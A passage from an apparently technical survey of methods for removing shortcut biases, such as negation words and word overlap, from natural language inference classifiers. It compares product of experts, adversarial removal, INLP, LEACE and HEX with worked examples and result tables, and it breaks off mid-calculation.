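The main model learns to reproduce the target s, which is almost uniform when β is close to 1 and equals the teacher's prediction when β is 0.

For a pair whose hypothesis contains "never", a bias-only model might give contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main model gives each label one third. The more negative the gradient of the loss with respect to the gold label's score, the more a training step raises that score. Under ordinary training, this gradient is 1/3 − 1 = −0.67, whatever the gold label. Under product of experts, the combined prediction is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the gradient is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if the gold label is contradiction and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 if it is neutral.

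The last column of the table applies the same formulas to many such pairs and gives the probability of contradiction that a main model would converge to if it could use only this cue. It assumes that 80% of the pairs are contradictions, as the bias-only model predicts. For confidence regularisation, it also assumes that the teacher gives the gold label a probability of 0.9.

| Method | Gradient, gold label contradiction | Gradient, gold label neutral | Learned probability of contradiction |
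|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.67 | −0.67 | 80% |
| Example reweighting | −0.13 | −0.60 | 47% |
| Product of experts | −0.20 | −0.90 | 33% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −0.03 | −0.54 | 16% |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.14 | −0.54 | 39% |

Product of experts removes the cue exactly, leaving the main model's probability of contradiction at one third. Reweighting removes only part of the cue. Debiased focal loss overcorrects in this example, so "never" would count as evidence against contradiction.

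The exact result for product of experts assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. They tested cases where this assumption fails by adding artificial cues to MNLI. In one version, a second token indicated whether the cue was reliable or random. Where the cue was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model and assigned only 22.5% probability, instead of 33%, to the label the cue indicated. Reweighting helped little with a different cue, which ruled out one label without indicating which of the other two was right. The bias-only model then assigned about 50% probability to the gold label on almost every example, so the weights were nearly all the same. Accuracy without the cue was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with product of experts.

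Clark and colleagues relaxed the independence assumption by multiplying log p_b by a factor that the main model learns to set for each example. The factor controls how much the bias-only model affects the combined prediction. In this variant, called the learned-mixin, the main model can still learn the shortcut by setting the factor to zero. A penalty term discourages this, but its strength has to be tuned, and Clark and colleagues had only the test set to tune it on.

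### Results on overlap and negation

The first experiments with BERT and MNLI gave fairly consistent results on HANS, a test set where word overlap is often misleading. All the debiased models in this table used a bias-only model with overlap features, and the figures are percent accuracy.

| Experiment | Method | HANS | Matched MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary training | 62.4 | 84.2 |
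| | Example reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| | Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary training | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| | Product of experts | 66.3 | 84.2 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | Ordinary training | 61.1 | 84.3 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 84.3 |

Apart from the learned-mixin, the methods gained four to eight points, lost at most 1.3 points on MNLI, and required no new sentences.

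Part of the change comes from the model answering "entailment" less often overall, as also happened with the subject-object swaps of Min and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report HANS accuracy separately for each label. With debiased focal loss, accuracy on non-entailment examples rose from 49% to 71% for the overlap rule, from 7% to 24% for the subsequence rule and from 20% to 50% for the constituent rule. On entailment examples, where the rules give the right answer, it fell by 5 to 12 points. The gains are much larger than the losses, so the model got better at distinguishing the two labels, but it still misclassified about three quarters of the non-entailment subsequence examples.

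The evidence is weaker for negation. He et al. tested their models on the negation stress test using F1, which combines how many entailments a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. BERT's F1 on entailments was very low throughout, at 2.4 with ordinary training, 7.3 with the hypothesis-only model as the correction and 17.9 with the bag-of-words sub-model. He et al. point out that the phrase added to each hypothesis makes the input unusual in ways unrelated to negation. Zhou and Bansal saw the opposite pattern with data augmentation, where appending phrases helped far more on the stress test than on natural sentences.

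Correcting with a hypothesis-only model does help on natural sentences. On the hard SNLI examples, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2% with product of experts and to 83.0% with debiased focal loss. In fact verification, where the bias-only model saw only the claim, product of experts raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3% with no loss on the ordinary development set. With the same method, Utama and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 57.9% to 61.7%, and lost 2.5 points on the development set. These scores measure only predictions, and a model could stop using a shortcut that its internal representations still contain.

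### Why ordinary accuracy falls

Since the shortcut also works on in-distribution test data, a model that stops using it loses some correct answers there. The model also has effectively less training data, because under product of experts, an example's gradient is close to zero when the bias-only model is nearly certain of the gold label.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues traced the lost accuracy of a product-of-experts model mainly to these examples. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy on MNLI returned to its original level, but the model again performed poorly on HANS.

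How much accuracy is lost depends on both models. He and colleagues combined three main models with three bias-only models, using product of experts throughout. These are the accuracies on matched MNLI, in percent:

| Main model | Ordinary training | Hypothesis-only | Bag-of-words | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
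| Decomposable Attention | 72.2 | 68.6 | 56.3 | 58.8 |

Decomposable Attention compares the words of the two sentences without using their order, so it has little left to learn once the bag-of-words sub-model has accounted for what it can predict. BERT can learn much more than word choice, and loses far less. Deleting the examples that the bias-only model gets right is worse still. With the hand-made features, it brought BERT down to 51.7%.

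The accuracy lost by weaker models matters when comparing reweighting with Zhou and Bansal's prediction-layer method, because their classifier encodes the sentences separately with a BiLSTM. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested InferSent, a model of the same kind, on SNLI with a hypothesis-only correction. Debiased focal loss raised its accuracy on the hard examples from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the full test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. Product of experts did better on both, with 73.7% on the hard examples and 80.4% on the full set. For BERT, neither method lowered full-set accuracy by more than a point.

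Confidence regularisation limits the loss of accuracy because the main model still learns from every example. In the "never" example, a contradiction gets a target of 0.47 for contradiction and 0.26 for each of the other labels, so the main model still learns the right answer, but with less confidence. Under product of experts, the bias-only model already accounts for most of the correct prediction, so the main model learns little from the example. With overlap as the target, confidence regularisation left MNLI accuracy unchanged, while product of experts lost 1.6 points on the matched test set for nearly the same HANS score.

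Only part of the eight-point gain on HANS comes from the bias-only model. Training on the teacher's predictions without flattening them raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, so the flattening accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain.

Confidence regularisation also removes less of the bias when the shortcut works on most training examples. In Quora Question Pairs, a paraphrase dataset, overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. The bias-only model gets 53% of the training examples right with a confidence above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most of the targets are close to uniform. Utama and colleagues tested the resulting models on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words. Most of the shortcut remained with confidence regularisation, which raised accuracy on non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 19.8%, while product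 of experts raised it to 49.9%. Accuracy on true paraphrases fell less with confidence regularisation, from 96.9% to 91.0%, compared with 71.0% with product of experts.

### Correcting one bias and worsening another

A good score on HANS does not show that a model has become more robust in general. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI with three bias-only models, one each for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. They then ran every trained model on every test. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the percentage accuracy with example reweighting and the second is with product of experts. The row for other datasets is an average over four NLI datasets and includes one correlation score.

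| Test | Ordinary training | Corrected for overlap | Corrected for hypothesis cues | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| Misleading patterns in one sentence | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | 64.8 / 64.2 | 67.1 / 68.9 | 64.9 / 66.9 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar | 85.6 | 87.0 / 87.8 | 86.0 / 85.0 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
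| Other NLI datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 57.5 / 56.7 | 57.9 / 57.5 |
| Ordinary MNLI data | 83.5 | 84.2 / 82.8 | 84.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

Correcting for overlap with product of experts gained 7.2 points on HANS but lost 3.8 on the test of patterns within a single sentence. That loss is about 14 of the test's roughly 370 examples and would mean little on its own, but reweighting produced a similar loss. The length correction was more clearly harmful, lowering accuracy on the 30,000 examples of HANS by 4 to 7 points. None of the six corrected models matched ordinary training on the other NLI datasets, although some of the differences are tiny.

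These side effects would follow from Alavi's additive rule if the removed shortcut had been helping on examples where another shortcut favors the wrong label. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Attempts to correct for all the biases at once have had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights from their three bias-only models, HANS accuracy fell to 54.6%. Including all three in a product of experts gave 61.5%, still below ordinary training. Training three separate reweighted models and combining their predictions worked, reaching 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, but it took three times the computation.

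Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a joint product of experts for overlap and hypothesis cues. It raised accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 68.0% and on the hard part of mismatched MNLI from 77.6% to 78.6%. Correcting for hypothesis cues alone had slightly lowered HANS accuracy, to 60.4%. The failed three-way combination used the same formula, so the extra length model is a likely cause of its failure, since that model lowered HANS accuracy when used alone.

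### Corrections without a named bias

A briefly trained network picks up several shortcuts at once, which might avoid the need to choose a single one to model. Utama and colleagues tested this by training ten copies of BERT on small samples of MNLI. The copies scored 79% to 85% on development examples that can be solved with overlap features and 56% to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar when the examples were split by hypothesis cues. One further run failed to learn anything, but such a failure is easy to notice and the run is easy to repeat.

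With such a copy as the bias-only model, product of experts reached 68.5% on HANS, about the same as with hand-made overlap features. But MNLI accuracy fell further, to 80.7%, because the copy solves more kinds of examples and so removes more of the training signal. Utama and colleagues recovered 1.2 points on MNLI by gradually weakening the correction during training, but lost 1.7 points on HANS. If the correction fades out completely by the end of training, the model goes back to using the shortcut.

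They also compared the two kinds of bias-only model on four other NLI datasets, using confidence regularisation. The version that targeted overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and lost about half a point on the other two. The version that used the briefly trained copy improved on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These gains are small, but they contrast with the losses that Liu, Zheng and colleagues found with targeted corrections.

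*Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues, uses the simplest form of this idea. It trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model on the same data, repeating the examples the first model got wrong several times. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy over the six negation groups rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. A method that directly minimises the loss of the worst group, but requires a group label for every training example, reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy and 81.4% average accuracy.

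The first model's errors identify the shortcut only roughly. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the worst group under ordinary training, were 2.2 times as common among these errors as in the training set, but they made up only 2.2% of the repeated examples. The method also requires tuning the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so they still needed to know that negation was the problem.

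## The case for removing label information from the embeddings

Liu and colleagues used a model's own errors to identify the hard examples, but they still had to know about negation to tune their method. Removing label information from the word embeddings could make that knowledge unnecessary. If the vectors for words such as "not" and "never" contain no information about the label, the later layers cannot use them as shortcuts. The training procedure treats every word alike, so it also covers cues that nobody has listed, such as the link between "also" and "neutral".

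Zhou and Bansal took the idea from research on gender bias, where it was one of the most common remedies, and tested whether it works for lexical bias too.

### From gender bias to hypothesis-only bias

Word embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text. One set of embeddings produced the analogy in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), which proposed a correction. The correction was meant to place neutral words such as "nurse" at equal distances from "he" and "she" while keeping links that belong to a word's meaning, such as the one between "man" and "father". As Gonen and Goldberg (2019) explain in *Lipstick on a Pig*, the method measures a word's gender bias as the dot product of its vector and the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". It then removes the component in the direction of that difference from every word that isn't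 gendered by definition.

Lexical bias has no ready-made direction in the embedding space. Zhou and Bansal point out that a word's association with a label comes from the model above the embeddings, not from the word itself. They therefore needed to remove it during training, and used gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to help models work in new domains.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) describe the technique in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. An encoder h turns a text x into a vector, and a classifier c predicts the task label y from that vector. An auxiliary predictor adv, called the adversary, predicts an unwanted attribute z. Between the encoder and the adversary sits a gradient-reversal layer g. In the forward direction it passes the vector on unchanged, and in the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ. All three parts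 can then train on a single sum:

L(c(h(x)), y) + L(adv(g(h(x))), z)

The adversary learns to predict z. The encoder receives the opposite gradient, so it learns vectors from which the adversary cannot predict z.

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to NLI, using an adversary that predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone. The cues don't need to be specified in advance, because anything that lets the adversary beat chance without the premise is a hypothesis-only bias. With InferSent, accuracy on the SNLI test set fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors, it did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the cues were still in the vectors even though the original adversary could no longer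 use them.

The word embeddings may be part of the reason. Even with a random encoder, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. Belinkov and colleagues kept the pretrained word embeddings fixed during training and suggested that future work apply adversarial training to the embeddings as well.

### Gradient reversal on every word

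Zhou and Bansal's method does apply it there. For a premise a with l_a words and a hypothesis b with l_b words, a training step works as follows:

1. The main classifier predicts the label in the usual way, which gives the classification loss L_c.
2. For each word of the premise, a small feed-forward network, the debiasing network, takes the word's embedding together with the sentence vector of the hypothesis and predicts the label. It does the same for each word of the hypothesis, with the sentence vector of the premise. The sum of its losses over all words is L_ed.
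3. The debiasing network changes its own weights to lower L_ed.
4. The gradient of L_ed flows back into the rest of the model with its sign reversed, so the word embeddings change in the direction that raises L_ed.

The total loss is

L(θ_c, θ_e, θ_ed) = L_c(θ_c, θ_e) − λ/(l_a + l_b) · L_ed(θ_e, θ_ed)

where θ_c are the weights of the prediction layer and θ_ed those of the debiasing network. Dividing by l_a + l_b turns the sum into an average per word, and λ sets how much debiasing counts relative to accuracy. The remaining weights, θ_e, include both the word embeddings and the sentence encoder. The reversed gradient therefore also changes how the model reads whole sentences, although Zhou and Bansal call this debiasing at the embedding level.

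Suppose again that 80% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions and the other two labels account for 10% each. A debiasing network that recognises the word can predict these proportions, for an average loss of 0.64. If the vector contained no information about the label, and the three labels were equally common, the best prediction would be one third for each, with a loss of 1.10. Gradient reversal pushes the vector for "never" towards containing no label information.

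The main classifier has to tell "never" from "often" to judge the pair correctly, but any vector that identifies "never" also allows a sufficiently powerful network to learn how frequently the word occurs with the contradiction label. Removing this information completely would mean giving "never" the same vector as words with different label statistics, and the classifier could then no longer determine what the hypothesis means.

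Giving the debiasing network the other sentence as input creates a further conflict. If the premise describes a man running, the word "asleep" in the hypothesis is good evidence of contradiction, but the method penalises embeddings that make this evidence available.

Zhou and Bansal compared three inputs for the debiasing network, listed in their results as emb_basic, emb_cond and sgl_sent. Their text names only two variants, emb_basic and ind_sent. By elimination, emb_cond takes a word and the other sentence, and sgl_sent is ind_sent. In emb_basic, the input is a single word, so the reversed gradient cannot reach the sentence encoder.

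The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI data and hard-half accuracy on the four bias tests, in percent.

| Input of the debiasing network | MNLI | Contradiction words, balanced | Contradiction words, Stress* | Overlap, balanced | Overlap, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 70.0 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 40.2 |
| One word (emb_basic) | 67.8 | 49.5 | 41.1 | 56.2 | 35.6 |
| One word and the other sentence (emb_cond) | 67.9 | 46.4 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
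| One sentence (sgl_sent) | 67.2 | 47.3 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 29.1 |

The single-word variant did best on contradiction words, gaining 4.2 points on the non-contradiction half of the balanced set. It lost 2.3 points on balanced overlap and 2.2 points on MNLI. Overall accuracy on the balanced contradiction-word set also fell slightly, from 70.6% to 70.3%. Since the two halves are equal in size, accuracy on the contradictions must have fallen from 95.9% to 91.1%. The model predicted contradiction less often, but it became no better at telling when that was the right answer.

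The figures also lack standard deviations. To keep training stable, Zhou and Bansal started every variant from the same trained baseline, which had average performance. The gain of 4.2 points is less than twice the undebiased classifier's standard deviation of 2.3 points on the same set. They report that using other values of λ, freezing the main model during training or switching to another optimisation algorithm did not produce a significantly larger improvement.

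### Why overlap bias survives neutral embeddings

None of the variants improved hard-half accuracy on overlap, and a small example shows why. Suppose an encoder adds up word vectors and ignores "the". The vectors are (2, 1) for "actor", (0, 3) for "paid" and (1, −1) for "judge". The premise is "The actor paid the judge".

- For the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", both sentence vectors are (3, 3), so h1 − h2 is (0, 0).
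- For "The judge thanked the actor", with "thanked" at (2, 0), the hypothesis vector is (5, 0), so h1 − h2 is (−2, 3).

A prediction layer can learn that a difference of zero means entailment, which is wrong for the first hypothesis. Debiasing might move "actor" to (−1, 2), "paid" to (1, 0), "judge" to (0, 4) and "thanked" to (1, 1). The premise and the first hypothesis would then both have the vector (0, 6), so their difference would still be (0, 0). The difference for the second hypothesis would be (0, −1), so the shortcut would work as well as before. Matching words cancel whatever their vectors are, and debiasing can hide the match only by giving different words the same vector.

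A BiLSTM will usually give the two sentences slightly different vectors, but a small difference can serve as the same cue. Zhou and Bansal conclude that most lexical biases arise where the model combines words, unlike gender bias, where removing the male association from "doctor" does help. Their argument is convincing for overlap, but it doesn't explain the weak results on contradiction words. A more likely cause of those results is the conflict between identifying a word and hiding its label statistics.

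The variant that takes a word and the other sentence as input could in principle detect some overlap, because the sentence vector may indicate whether the word also occurs in that sentence. Yet it had the lowest hard-half accuracy on the balanced overlap set. In preliminary attempts, Zhou and Bansal also found gradient reversal with a bag-of-words sub-model less effective than their prediction-layer method.

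### Erasing a concept with linear algebra

Adversarial training is also hard to get working. *BLIND* (2022), which deals with demographic bias, reports that an early attempt was "highly unstable and impractical". Linear concept erasure avoids training two networks against each other. It computes a projection that removes one concept from a trained model's vectors. Most applications use vectors for whole texts, so in a sentence-pair classifier the natural place to apply it is the hypothesis vector or the pair representation. The concept would have to be something like "the hypothesis contains a negation word", because erasing the NLI label itself from the input of a linear prediction layer would remove the information that layer needs to predict the label.

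Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. For a concept with two values, it has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. Its weights form a direction w, scaled here to length one.
2. Replace each vector x by x − (w · x)w, which removes everything that this classifier used.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the result and repeat, until none does better than guessing the most frequent value.

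Several rounds are necessary because a concept usually shows up in many directions. In GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier separated the most male-biased from the most female-biased words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions from word pairs such as "he" and "she".

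INLP can need many rounds because some rounds achieve little. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains that the direction of INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, depends mainly on points close to the boundary between the two classes, so most points may remain easy to separate after the projection. In part-of-speech experiments with BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions but still left some part-of-speech information.

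*LEACE* (2023) solves the problem in one step. The method, least-squares concept erasure, rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when the vectors have the same mean for every value of the concept. The reason is that under a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor does at least as well on average if the mean of its class replaces each vector. If all the means coincide, nothing is left to tell the classes apart. The formula is

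r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The formula subtracts the average vector E[x] and applies a whitening matrix W, which gives the data equal variance in all directions. The projection P then picks out the part correlated with the concept. The pseudoinverse W⁺ returns this part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x. Among all linear maps (with an added constant) that make the means equal, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For the part-of-speech concept, which has 18 values, it removes only 17 dimensions.

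The guarantee has three limits that matter for NLI:

- **It covers only linear predictors.** Suppose that one coordinate is −3 or 3 for hypotheses with a negation word and −1 or 1 for the others. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a network that looks at the size of the number can separate them perfectly. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to 49.3% on gender, a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Many prediction layers, including Zhou and Bansal's, are networks of this kind.
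- **It covers prediction loss, not ranking.** *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still carry information about which of two examples is more likely to have the concept, even when the means are equal.
- **It holds over the whole dataset.** The means may be equal overall and still differ among, say, the neutral pairs alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on examples of a single, randomly chosen task label.

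The last limit may help explain a result in *LEACE*, which used BERT to predict professions from biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the gap between men and women in how often their professions were correctly recognised from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the resulting vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

### What removal leaves behind

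Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiased word embeddings still contained gender information. Using embeddings corrected with the 2016 method, they grouped the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because the correction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. Embeddings of words associated with contradiction could keep similar clusters after debiasing.

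Elazar and Goldberg found that gradient reversal left some information about race in the embeddings. They trained a model to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which had been inferred from location and wording. The adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, where chance is 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, which reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. An adversary's failure during training is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

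To find where the remaining information about race was, they also combined the embeddings of one model with the recurrent encoder of another. One model had no adversary, and the other had five. The table shows how accurately, in percent, a new network recovered race.

| | Embeddings trained without adversary | Embeddings trained with adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained without adversary | 64.5 | 67.8 |
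| Encoder trained with adversaries | 59.3 | 54.8 |

Replacing only the embeddings did not reduce the leakage, while replacing only the encoder removed about a third of the leakage above chance. Race in tweets is a different problem from contradiction words in NLI, but this result weakens the case for debiasing the word vectors.

### What removal takes with it

The opposite failure is to remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces this failure to the auxiliary classifier. If negation and contradiction occur together in the data, a classifier trained to detect negation will also use the genuine evidence for contradiction, even where negation alone would be enough for perfect accuracy, because using both can increase the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

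Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is the genuine evidence for contradiction and the second is the presence of a negation word. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate, and predicts contradiction when it is positive, has no negation bias. INLP should remove the direction (0, 1), but its auxiliary classifier learns (0.6, 0.8). Two contradictions with equally good evidence then move as follows:

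- With a negation word, (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24), and the classifier no longer predicts contradiction.
- Without one, (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), and it still does.

The projection has made an unbiased classifier depend on negation.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on a two-label version of MNLI (contradiction or not). They first trained a classifier that did not use negation, by giving it only examples with the same value of the negation concept. INLP should not have changed its predictions, but accuracy eventually fell to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and the label. Stopping early does not reliably solve the problem, since in a synthetic task the classifier relied more on the unwanted concept after the first rounds than before.

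On MNLI examples that go against the correlation, adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate than a classifier that doesn't use the concept. The gap was smaller than with ordinary training but still well above zero. Adversarial training also introduced the bias when it started from an unbiased classifier.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already found that INLP lowers accuracy more when the attribute it removes is more strongly correlated with the label. In their experiments on tweets, it lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were unrelated, and from 84% to 67% when 80% of the positive tweets came from one group. This matters for MNLI, where negation and contradiction are strongly correlated.

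Negation is also part of a sentence's meaning. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from single layers of BERT, and the effect depended on the layer. Erasure at layer 6 lowered accuracy on an NLI test of polarity from 59% to 45.7%, but erasure at some other layers helped, apparently by removing misleading similarities between the vectors.

### Replies from the defenders

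One way to remove information that a single adversary leaves in the embeddings is to use more adversaries. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) trains several hypothesis-only adversaries at once. It then freezes the encoder, trains 20 new classifiers on its vectors and reports the highest accuracy among them, which is a much stricter check than the adversary's own score. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task.

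Others argue that partial removal is still useful. *HypoNLI* (2020) calls adversarial debiasing feasible for NLI models with separate sentence vectors, if patterns found in the data guide it. Belinkov and colleagues had some success with a second method, which swaps in a random premise for some training pairs and reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder. In one setting, it reduced the rate of contradiction predictions by 43% to 88% for ten strong cue words, including "nobody" and "sleeping". But even the setting with the best validation accuracy lost 5.9 points on the SNLI test set. Both papers deal with cues in the hypothesis, so neither offers a remedy for overlap.

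Adversarial training and INLP also fail in different ways, so the choice between them depends on the goal. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compares them on a task with a protected attribute and reports task accuracy of 74.3% for a single adversary and 68.5% for INLP. A classifier recovered the attribute from the hidden vectors with 84.3% accuracy after adversarial training and 66.6% after INLP. However, its accuracy when using the model's predictions was lower after adversarial training (61.5%) than after INLP (66.2%).

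LEACE partly addresses the objection about lost information, because it needs no auxiliary classifier and removes far fewer dimensions than INLP, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. In MNLI, contradictions are much more common among hypotheses with a negation word than among those without one, so the two groups' mean vectors will also differ in whatever distinguishes contradictions from other pairs. LEACE makes the means equal, which removes some of that information too.

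Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their projection, SPLICE, has to satisfy two conditions:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance between the vectors and the concept, and Σ_xy is the covariance between the vectors and the task label. LEACE uses the first condition. The second keeps the linear relation between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Both can hold only if the directions for the concept and the label differ.

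Holstege and colleagues also prove that the second condition makes no difference when a linear prediction layer is refitted without regularisation. The layer's predictions are then the same after SPLICE as after LEACE, because both projections discard the same directions. SPLICE can help when the prediction layer stays frozen, as is common with large language models, or when refitting includes a penalty on large weights. For a small NLI classifier with a linear prediction layer that is easy to refit, SPLICE recovers nothing that LEACE has lost unless the refit includes such a penalty.

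## The case for an orthogonality constraint on the prediction layer

Removing information from a vector can also remove something the classifier needs. Zhou and Bansal therefore left the word embeddings intact and constrained how the prediction layer uses them. They had observed that models which exploit contradiction words or word overlap rely on simple features and tend to ignore word order. They train a second, deliberately weak model that has no access to word order, and subtract from the main model's label scores whatever the weak model's scores can explain. The main model can then lower its loss only by learning something the weak model does not capture, such as who did what to whom.

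The weak model is a bias-only model, as in the reweighting methods. But the subtraction here is a linear regression over a whole batch of examples, while product of experts adjusts the loss of each example separately.

### Origins in image classification

The technique, called HEX (short for heteroscedastic regression), comes from *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019). If most of the smiling people in a set of photographs are outdoors, an image classifier may learn to recognise the outdoors instead of the smile. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent this without using images from the new settings where the classifier would be used.

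Their weak model is a small module based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, an old computer-vision technique that counts how often two pixel values occur next to each other. The counts capture texture but very little shape. To check this, they trained the module to recognise digits from a mixture of four datasets, then tested what a simple classifier could predict from its output. The classifier identified which dataset an image came from with 73.8% accuracy, but the digit with only 16.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. For an ordinary one-layer network, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%.

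HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2% on a standard test in which the classifier is trained on three styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and has to recognise objects in a fourth. The best competing method reached 70.3%, but it used a model about three times as large and labels for the style of every training image.

On photographs of office objects, HEX raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test images had different backgrounds from the training images. It lowered accuracy from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8% in two other settings, where some training images had much the same backgrounds as the test images. A classifier that ignores the background should show this pattern, because it can't use a familiar background as a clue.

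The weak model also has to be unable to learn the features that the main classifier needs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the texture module with an ordinary network, accuracy fell faster as the correlation between background and label grew. They think the ordinary network also learned the real content of the images, which HEX then removed.

### The bag-of-words sub-model

For NLI, Zhou and Bansal replaced the texture module with a bag-of-words sub-model, which processes a sentence pair in four steps:

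1. It looks up the embedding of every word.
2. A self-attention layer lets each word's vector draw on the other words in the same sentence. The layer has no position embeddings, the vectors that normally indicate where each word stands.
3. The sub-model averages the resulting vectors into one vector per sentence.
4. It combines the two sentence vectors in the same way as the main classifier and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. The output is u_bow.

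"The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" contain the same words, so self-attention produces the same set of vectors for both. The averages of those vectors are identical, so the sub-model can't tell the sentences apart. But it can learn both lexical biases, because the word "never" changes the hypothesis vector and high overlap makes the difference between the sentence vectors small. Nobody has to list these cues, since the sub-model finds them itself. Zhou and Bansal added self-attention to capture which words occur together, and found that it improved the results.

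### How the projection works

The main model, a BiLSTM that does see word order, produces its own vector for the pair, u_main. A final network f then turns the two vectors into label scores. It does this three times with the same weights, replacing one of the vectors with zeros in two of the cases:

F_A = f([u_bow; u_main])
F_P = f([0; u_main])
F_G = f([u_bow; 0])

F_A uses both models, F_P only the main model and F_G only the bag-of-words sub-model. For a training batch of n sentence pairs, each of these is a matrix with n rows and three columns, one for each label. The projection is

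F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A

For each label, the formula finds the linear combination of the columns of F_G that best predicts the column of F_A and subtracts it from that column, leaving the residual of a linear regression.

A small example uses one column, the contradiction scores, and a batch of four pairs. The hypotheses of the first two pairs contain "never", so the bag-of-words sub-model scores those pairs 1 and the others 0, which gives F_G = (1, 1, 0, 0). The combined scores are F_A = (3, 1, 0, 2).

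- F_GᵀF_G is 1 + 1 = 2, and F_GᵀF_A is 3 + 1 = 4, so the regression coefficient is 4/2 = 2.
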